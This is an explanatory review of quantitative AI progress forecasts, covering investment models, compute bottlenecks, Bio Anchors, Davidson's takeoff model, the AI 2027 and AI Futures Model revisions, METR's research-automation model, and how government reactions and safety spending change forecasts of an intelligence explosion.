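In the standard version, the planner knows from the start how much computing it will take to automate each further share of the world's work, so it invests heavily long before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation would create that much value annually, bringing it forward by one year would be worth almost $50 trillion, well above the $25 trillion investment.

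The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table actually spent $381 billion in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the planner's $25 trillion. Five smaller owners of AI data centres added about $38 billion. The $755 billion forecast for 2026 is 3 percent of the planner's figure.

Potlogea and Ho tried two ways to close the gap. Companies might invest too little because competitors share the benefits of their research, but allowing for this barely changed the planner's initial spending. Spending changed more when they also added a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks. It fell to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around 40 times what the five companies spent.

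Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' dislike of risks they can't quantify. Investors may also see flaws in the model. Potlogea and Ho take the results as at least some evidence that current investment is too low, but say this should be weighed against the harm that AI development may do to others.

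The gap is also evidence against the assumption of foresight. Under GATE's standard settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. A planner who expects such growth should invest heavily, but investors who doubt it will not, even if they calculate just as carefully. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a short introduction to the model, accordingly advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description.

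Foresight strongly affects the timing of a forecast. An investor with foresight increases spending mostly before the returns from AI arrive, whereas a company that can spend only what it earns expands afterwards. The version of GATE with uncertainty falls between these cases. All the possible futures look the same until AI reaches a level where progress might stop. If progress continues, the planner becomes more confident and invests more, so spending rises after good news, as the companies' plans did in 2026. GATE leaves out competition between companies, which might spend less than a planner because they can't borrow enough, or more because they fear falling behind.

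### What actual spending implies

Wachter and Wachter reverse the calculation. They take investment as given and ask what companies must expect from AI to justify it. In their model, the most profitable amount of capital is

K = z × [αΩ/(r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α))

where z is current productivity in the AI sector, α is capital's share of income, r is the return that investors require and δ is the rate at which equipment loses value. Expectations enter through

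Ω = (1 − q) + qB^(1 − α)

where q is the probability of a boom next year and B is the factor by which a boom would multiply productivity. If no boom is possible, Ω is 1.

They calculate that a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity would justify the investment projected through 2027. Suppose α is one third and companies see a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold boom. Ω is then 1.47, and the companies want 78 percent more capital than they would without that chance, before any boom has happened.

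If buyers stop expecting the boom, they suddenly have 78 percent more equipment than they want. Because equipment loses 20 percent of its value a year, they could stop buying for about two and a half years. Computing capacity would stop growing even though AI was as capable as before.

Wachter and Wachter use current investment and a range of assumptions about later booms to calculate that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030. Investors therefore seem to expect much more than Acemoglu's 0.7 percent, and much less than GATE's planner. This inference assumes companies invest to maximise their value. If some overspend to keep up with rivals, their spending exaggerates what they expect from AI.

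### Scarce chips, loans and the size of the economy

More money doesn't buy proportionally more computing if chip makers can't expand. Suppose they produce 1 percent more chips when the price rises 1 percent. Doubling spending then multiplies both the price and the number of chips by 1.41, so the elasticity of computing with respect to spending is 0.5 instead of 1. In the earlier example with a total of 1.05, the two money loops fall from 0.55 to 0.275, and the total drops to 0.78. Progress would accelerate only if chip makers produced more than 10 percent more chips for a 1 percent higher price. That might happen over a decade, as companies build new factories, but not within a year.

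There are signs of such a shortage. Todd notes that the price of renting an AI chip had been falling by about 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that growth could continue at that rate, because not enough computing power was available.

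A high price weakens the loop at first, but it also encourages companies to build. Todd suggests that if AI could fully replace an office worker, a chip that rents for about $2 an hour might become worth far more, which would justify much larger investments. Electricity supply may respond more slowly than chip production. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the limits on future computing, and GATE's formula for the cost of fast expansion does not fully capture this limit. Local opposition can also delay data centres.

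Companies that lack the revenue to build must borrow or sell shares. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five large companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. They estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027. Part of that spending depends on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Amazon would have less reason to build if investors stopped funding either company.

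Even patient investors can raise spending faster than the economy grows only for a limited time. The five companies' spending should nearly double in 2026, to about 0.7 percent of world output. If it kept growing at that rate and world output stayed constant, it would equal world output in a little over seven years. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies that growth will slow to 44 percent.

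Suppose spending eventually grows by 5 percent a year, like an ordinary economy, and computing again gets 30 percent cheaper each year. Companies can then buy 1.5 times as much computing each year, whereas the world's supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Spending can rise faster if AI speeds up economic growth. For that to happen, AI must already be useful across much of the economy, whereas the research loop requires only that it be good at research.

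### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments. After an adjustment period of some months,

growth rate of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

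where γ is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute, and λ/β is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when computing for experiments doubles. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

When growth in computing slows in this model, companies train smaller models and run fewer experiments than they otherwise would. Suppose γ is 0.5, λ/β is 1 and computing has been growing 4-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency then also grows 4-fold a year, effective compute 16-fold and the time horizon 4-fold. If growth in computing falls to 2-fold a year, growth in algorithmic efficiency also falls to 2-fold, and the horizon grows 2-fold a year. A forecaster who assumed that algorithmic efficiency would still grow 4-fold a year would predict 2.8-fold annual growth in the horizon, or 23-fold over three years instead of 8-fold.

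Whitfill and colleagues checked the assumption that γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Llama models of every size used the same training data, so the ratio of data to model size was not constant. Adjusting for this improved the linear fit.

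They then used OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, it would do so seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after growth slows.

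These dates already look too late. At the pace in METR's November report, the time horizon of leading models grows from a working week to a working month by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay later milestones.

The proportional rule may also have failed. Until 2025, OpenAI's computing grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon, which grew about 3.3-fold a year. Horizons now grow about 10-fold a year, so if the rule still held, growth in computing would have sped up by a similar amount. The 3.3-fold growth in the world's AI chips suggests that it has not, although research computing at the leading companies may have grown faster than the total. Training models to reason or using AI to help with research could explain why horizons sped up more. The model leaves out AI's help with research because it assumes that only computing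 limits algorithmic progress, so it cannot produce a software-only explosion.

Whitfill and colleagues also take OpenAI's budget as given. If slower progress disappoints customers and investors, the budget will shrink further. Suppose that each percentage point lost from the growth rate of computing lowers the growth rate of the time horizon by one point, which in turn lowers computing growth by another half a point. An initial loss of 10 points then leads to further losses of 5, 2.5 and so on, for an eventual total of 20. The same feedback would amplify an unexpected breakthrough, as long as companies could find enough chips.

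## The same forecasts with and without feedback loops

Forecasters often change a model's data in the same revision that adds a feedback loop, so the old and new forecast dates alone don't show how much of the change came from the loop. Several well-known AI forecasts include enough detail to separate the two effects.

### Bio Anchors, with every input on a schedule

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report (2020), the leading long-range AI forecast of the early 2020s, estimates when a company could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based the amount of computing required on several biological comparisons, such as the computing done by a human brain. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes three trends in the model that do not depend on what AI can do: algorithmic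 progress lowers the computing requirement at a steady rate, chips improve at a steady rate, and companies spend more on each training run.

The forecast then comes down to a division. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's review of the report, puts the distance still to cover at about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that Cotra's inputs imply, covering that distance takes

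12 / log₁₀(2.5) = 30 years

which gives 2050, about the report's median date.

Two of Cotra's three scheduled inputs, spending and the price of computing, have roughly followed the paths she set, although she ignored the possibility that companies would train their models for longer. The third input was algorithmic progress. Algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, but she had assumed 30 percent. She started from the OpenAI study of image recognition, in which efficiency rose by about 68 percent a year, and lowered the rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but had no way to do so for a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that this image benchmark was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

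Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, with computing contributing 3.6-fold and algorithms 3-fold. The same division then gives about 12 years, or 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2036. If training compute grew 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the date would be 2030.

This correction of about 20 years doesn't involve a feedback loop from AI to research. METR judges that AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so AI cannot have caused much of the extra progress. Cotra's date was late mainly because a fixed rate had the wrong value. Hobbhahn had objected in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that the report used single values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The report gave early dates a chance of 10 percent or less, and it would probably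 have given them a higher chance if it had used a range for each rate.

### Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up research and attracts money

Tom Davidson rebuilt Bio Anchors in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. He kept a similar estimate of the computing that advanced AI requires but calculated most of the other quantities within the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three sectors, which produce ordinary goods, chip research and software research. Each uses capital, labour and computing, and part of the output pays for more of these inputs. As AI improves, it takes over tasks in all three sectors. Only the human workforce and general productivity follow preset schedules.

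Davidson forecast when AI would be able to do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors with the same distribution of training requirements. The feedback loops explain only part of the ten-year difference, because Davidson also let companies spend more on the largest training run and allowed that running huge numbers of AI copies might make up for lower ability.

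The effect of the loops is clearer in Davidson's estimate of *takeoff*, the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 percent of them. The evidence for this gap is weak, so he considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. At the low end, human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20 percent of the tasks, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to close the gap, which takes about ten times as much compute. At the high end, people may have automated over 80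 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from automating the rest.

Davidson expects people's investment alone to raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. At that constant rate, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. He then adds further details one at a time.

| Version | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
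|---|---|
| Constant growth of 3.2-fold a year | 8 |
| Detailed model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Same model, with AI doing part of the work | about 5 |
| Median of simulations with uncertain inputs | about 3 |

Automation causes the fall from 12 years to 5. Davidson estimates that AI speeds up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 when it can do 20 percent of the tasks, and by about 1.8 when it can do 40 percent. The factor keeps rising as AI crosses the gap. The example below assumes that each of the four tenfold steps would take 3 years without AI's help, and uses invented speedup factors.

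| Step | Speed-up | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 8 | 0.4 |

The total is 5 years instead of 12. More than 70 percent of the 5 years is spent on the first two steps, when AI still helps only modestly. Raising the last speed-up from 8 to 80 would save only about four months. A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on how useful AI is long before it can do everything.

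The fall from 5 years to 3 has other causes. In the simulations, the gap cannot be larger than the distance between today's AI and full automation, which cuts the typical gap to about 2,000-fold and the takeoff to about 4 years. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which strengthens the loop and shortens the takeoff by about another year. Takeoff times vary widely, with one simulation in ten taking less than 0.8 years and one in ten taking more than 12.5.

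At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten reports, effective compute rises 10,000-fold in 3.9 years even if the growth rate stays constant, so a rise that fast would not by itself show that feedback loops were operating.

### The moment when investors wake up

Davidson represents the investment loop with a threshold called *wake-up*. Before wake-up, spending on AI grows at roughly its existing rate. Once AI can do about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, everyone recognises its potential, and spending grows as fast as weapons production in wartime or the chip industry in its best years.

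Davidson guessed that wake-up would come around 2034. In a 2023 review of the model, Astral Codex Ten considered that far too late and said the single jump was a simplification of a gradual process. Wachter and Wachter's figures support both points, since the large companies' spending was already rising steeply by 2025. A rule that stops investors from reacting until a chosen threshold has the opposite fault to the GATE planner, who invests before AI earns much.

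The threshold also depends on a questionable formula. The model uses the gap between the compute requirements for 20 and 100 percent to calculate how much compute the easiest tasks need. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much effective compute as Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20 percent unchanged, the formula lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks, and wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner. There is no obvious reason why investors should become enthusiastic earlier if the hardest tasks need more compute.

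Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to the model's settings move the dates without changing the explosive shape of the growth curve. Growth does not explode if extra researchers contribute almost nothing, or if the tasks AI cannot do delay everything else. It also does not explode under the model's "conservative" settings.

New data have moved the dates about as much as Davidson's structural changes did. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, reran the model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. With the same feedback loops, full automation moved from around 2040 to around 2030. The time from wake-up to full automation changed much less, from 4 years to between 2 and 3. In this model, growth not caused by AI is the main influence on when automation begins, and the loops matter more for how quickly it finishes.

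### Extending METR's trend, and the AI 2027 models

By 2025, forecasters could extend a trend in AI capability and no longer needed to compare computers with brains. The simplest method extrapolates the time horizon itself. For example, going from tasks that take a working week to ones that take a working year requires about 5.6 doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, an AI would reach a one-year horizon in mid-2028.

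The AI Futures Project replaced this schedule with a loop in the models it published alongside AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the near future from April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The separate models forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the work of 30 times as many programmers as a company has, each as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast.

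One of these models starts from METR's trend. As AI improves, it speeds up software research, so effective compute and the time horizon grow faster. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028 if the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and in January 2027 if it grows faster than that. Both versions include the research loop, and the 20-month difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve that converts effective compute into time horizon.

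### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main complaint was that the curves had little support in theory or data. In the accelerating version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. METR's data did not require that rule, and other curves that fit about as well gave very different dates.

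A rule like this also makes the starting point nearly irrelevant. If the first doubling takes 5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, whatever the starting horizon. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month, excluding any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
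| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

Making an AI's horizon 900 times shorter delays the target by only one year on the accelerating curve, compared with four years on the exponential. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore determines much of the forecast, regardless of how capable AI is.

titotal also criticised the assumed path of AI's contribution to research between 2025 and the superhuman coder. This affects the loop directly, since a large speed-up in the early years brings every later milestone forward.

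The AI Futures Project still defends an accelerating curve. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, and that AI's time horizon will then be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a fair argument that the time horizon must at some point rise faster than an exponential, if "time horizon" means what it seems to mean. It doesn't show when that will happen, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last. The group also says that a sudden jump is possible, and it lets users of its newer model choose an exponential.

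Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought this was more likely due to a temporary boost from training models to reason than a sign that time horizons follow an accelerating curve. Scores on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and nobody expects those to follow such a curve.

The group has conceded much more about AI's contribution to research. It found that its AI 2027 model had a bug in how it projected the speed-ups over time and had omitted diminishing returns to software research.

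### The AI Futures Model's three stages

In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, computing and human staff follow preset schedules, while software efficiency responds to AI's work. The model uses the same equations throughout, but different parts of the feedback loop dominate in each of three stages.

The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding. The company can then run experiments sooner, so its algorithms improve faster and raise effective compute further. Limited compute for experiments weakens this loop.

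In the second stage, AI improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters because faster coding helps little once computing power limits how many experiments can run. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The model tests whether better taste alone, with no extra computing or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. AI 2027 used values of 1.56 and 2.77 for the returns to software research, so each doubling took between 64 and 78 percent as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, which corresponds to returns of about 0.8. The doublings get faster in 38 percent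 of the simulations.

The research loop was above the threshold in the 2025 models and is below it in the median case of the model that replaced them. A rapid takeoff is still possible because the new model includes growth in computing, which AI 2027 left out. With Lifland's settings, AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years in 43 percent of simulations. He raised this to 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the economy.

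### Why the forecast moved by three to five years

With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, 3¼ years later than the exponential version of the old model and 5 years later than the accelerating version. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Delay | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is automated | about 2 years | strength of the research loop |
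| Experiments need computing | about 1 year | a limit on the research loop |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | about 1 year | fixed schedules |
| New parameters, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year | fit to data |

A weaker feedback loop therefore accounts for about three of the five years. Part of the largest item comes from the old model's lack of diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever in the old model, but most of that gain in growth would fade in the Jones equation.

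For example, suppose that efficiency doubles every year without AI's help, because research effort is rising just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Let β be 0.5, and let AI double research output from the first day. Growth is then twice as fast at first, 1.33 times as fast after two years and 1.14 times as fast after four. Over the four years, efficiency rises

- 16-fold without AI
- 49-fold with AI and diminishing returns
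- 256-fold with AI under the old assumption.

The old model also assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual research speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the superhuman coder made research 9 times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would make it 3 times as fast. The new model gives smaller speed-ups for AIs short of the superhuman coder. About half of this difference comes from the bug, and the rest comes from more cautious interpolation.

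Weaker help before full automation has such a large effect because it applies for the whole period before the milestone. In the four-step example of Davidson's gap, removing the speed-ups of 1.4 and 2 from the first two steps would add 2.4 years, almost as much as the 2.6 years added by removing the speed-up of 8 from the last step.

The shape of the time-horizon curve still matters more than any single item in the table. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from the accelerating curve to an exponential delays the Automated Coder by 5 years, to 2034. If the exponential has a doubling time of about 4 months, the date is 2030.

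### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts for the Automated Coder soon moved earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's median, including adjustments for things the model leaves out.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

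The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), kept the same feedback loop but used METR's new version of the time-horizon data and added recently released models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one. In a plain extrapolation that originally needed ten more doublings, those two changes shorten the wait from 55 months to 34.

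In August the group added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows which time horizon it corresponds to. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, so the wait is

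5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. If uplift today were only 1.2, the same formula would give May 2029.

This simple version also follows a fixed schedule, but it extrapolates AI's help with research. In the full model, AI's help raises the growth rate of effective compute, and uplift accelerates as the last coding tasks become automatable. The other new method ties the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about 10-fold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. In this method's forecast, slower growth in computing slows the growth of capability and therefore revenue, but revenue doesn't pay for more computing.

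Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. These estimates are less independent than they look, because all three use the same model of research and the same schedules for computing and staff. He also compares events with the AI 2027 scenario, and the group estimates that AI is progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

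Two of the August changes concern the feedback loop. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the earlier version also treated today's rate of progress as if people alone had produced it. AI already contributes to that rate, so the earlier version counted some of AI's help twice, which made the forecast too early.

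None of these revisions is large compared with the uncertainty. In August, Lifland forecast a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### METR's simpler model

METR's eight-parameter model of February 2026 shows how little the loop can matter when other inputs are growing quickly. Its author, Thomas Kwa, left out research taste. He also left out time horizons, because assumptions about how they accelerate could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The two main equations are

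dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/CS)^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. L and C follow preset schedules, while S and f respond. As in Eth and Davidson's example, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so their effort on each is L/(1 − f), which is 100L when AI can do 99 percent of the tasks. AI never automates everything, and it cannot replace people on the remaining tasks.

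The median simulation passes 99 percent automation in late 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start.

Very little of this comes from the loop. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so 100 times as much human effort per task makes progress only 2.6 times as fast. The exponent for computing, ζ, is much larger, at about 0.69, so the scheduled 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing nearly doubles the pace of research every year, even without any contribution from AI.

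Solving the equations with every parameter at the middle of its range gives 99 percent automation in early 2033. If AI's contribution to research stays at its January 2026 level, while its abilities continue to grow with effective compute, the date moves to late 2033. Removing the feedback therefore delays it by about nine months.

The loop is also too weak to sustain itself. When AI does most of the research, 1 percent more efficiency raises the effort on each remaining task by about v percent, which speeds up research by α × v percent. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23. Ideas getting harder to find subtracts β, which is at least 0.3, so the growth exponent always stays below 1, and progress with fixed computing and staff would fade. A forecast of near-total automation in the early 2030s therefore doesn't need a self-sustaining loop, though Kwa's assumptions, which were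 chosen to be conservative, don't rule one out.

The schedules and the speed of automation matter more. Even if ideas quickly get harder to find (β = 0.9), the median date is still 2034. It moves beyond 2036 only if AI needs more than about 37 times as much effective compute to go from doing half of research tasks to 73 percent. Kwa considers a test against earlier years impractical, because AI did too little research before 2025 for the effect to show.

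Kwa's date is close to the December 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Model, but the two models predict different milestones and share many inputs, including roughly the same computing schedule after 2030. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the schedule is right. Kwa expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Lifland and colleagues likewise make their August dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

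## Governments that react, and forecasts that change what people do

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments take this advice, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive later than forecast.

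A forecast of this kind is *conditional*, meaning that it gives the probability of an outcome if something else holds, while an *unconditional* forecast takes everything into account. Readers easily mistake one for the other, and the post's full title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the condition. Most of the forecasts described so far have a similar condition, stated or not. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, keep policy outside their model but note that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow AI deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

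The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be on a fast path, which would produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody intervened, or on a slow path, which would not. Suppose also that governments would intervene in time on 40 percent of the fast paths and on none of the slow ones, because fast progress is what alarms them. The forecaster could then correctly give any of these probabilities:

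- 50 percent, if nobody were able to intervene
- 30 percent, with everything considered
- 38 percent, on learning that nobody did intervene.

The last figure is below 50 percent because a lack of intervention is a sign of slow progress. Out of 100 cases, governments leave 30 fast paths and 50 slow ones alone, so fast paths make up 38 percent of the cases without intervention. This makes conditional forecasts hard to score. Someone who checked only those cases would find that the AI arrived in 38 percent of them, and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster who said 50 percent was overconfident.

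### Threshold, delay and effect

A modeller needs a reaction rule to turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. In a simple rule, a government changes its policy some time after AI capability or harm from AI passes a threshold, and AI growth then slows. If the government fears a rival more than it fears AI, growth speeds up instead.

Suppose that AI's time horizon, a measure of its capability, doubles every four months, and a government needs two years to pass a law and start enforcing it. The time horizon doubles six times in those two years, so it is 64 times as long when enforcement starts as it was when the government began work on the law. Over the same two years, it would grow 13-fold at the 196-day doubling time of 2019–2025 and about 100-fold at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November report.

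The table starts when AI passes the threshold, at a level of 1. Restrictions lengthen the doubling time from four months to twelve, and a race shortens it to three.

| Years after the threshold | No reaction | Restrictions after 6 months | Restrictions after 2 years | Race after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 181 |
| 3 | 512 | 16 | 128 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 32 | 256 | 46,000 |

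The early and late restrictions are equally strict, but the late ones leave AI 8 times as capable in every later year. A government can make up for a long delay by choosing a lower threshold. For example, a government with a two-year delay might want a law in force when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. It must then start when the time horizon is 2,000/64 = 31 hours, a level that leading models have already passed.

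Delay matters even more if growth is explosive. The earlier curve with a growth exponent of 1.5 goes to infinity after 2.9 years. If a government begins a two-year process at the end of the first year, when AI has reached 2.3 times its starting level, it finishes at the end of the third year, after the curve has gone to infinity.

Policy can also change the strength of a feedback loop. In the earlier example, the company's loops added up to 1.05, and a 1 percent gain in capability raised its budget by 0.5 percent. If regulation that tightens as AI improves lowers that 0.5 to 0.3, the total falls to 0.83 and progress fades. If governments in a race subsidise the leading companies and raise the figure to 0.7, the total rises to 1.27. Because the company was so close to the threshold of 1, lowering the figure to just 0.45 would have stopped the acceleration.

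Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI progress during such an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to respond faster by preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. In one of their calculations, which uses uncertain estimates and assumes no further bottlenecks, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If a government then started work on a law that took two years to pass, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in 20 years at today's pace.

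Governments may also fail to notice that AI has passed the threshold. Companies use their newest AI internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to report. They also say that, besides regulating or subsidizing AI, governments might take or threaten pre-emptive action against a rival country, because that country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

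### Richer societies that buy more safety

The reaction rules above are simple assumptions. Some economists instead derive the response from what a society wants, as the GATE model does for investment. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), new technology makes people richer but also raises the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction:

consumption = Ax

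risk per year = hA^a x^b

Here A is the level of technology and h is a constant. The planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning dangerous products. The exponents a and b are the elasticities of risk with respect to technology and to x, and b is larger than a. If a is 1 and b is 2, doubling A and halving x leaves consumption unchanged and halves the risk.

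While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and risk rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner starts spending on safety and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar models in which pollution rises and later falls as countries develop.

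In one illustration, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year. The risk rises for about 25 years, to nearly 0.2 percent a year, and then declines. In the long run, so much of the gains from technology goes to safety that consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, while risk falls by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. That chance is above zero only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of a little extra consumption. Otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

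Faster technology can raise or lower total risk, depending on whether policy responds to it. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 × A × x, where A is the level of technology and safety measures reduce x on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because the safety measures fall behind. When the planner sets x in response to technology, faster progress reduces total risk, since society spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes rich enough to buy safety sooner. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

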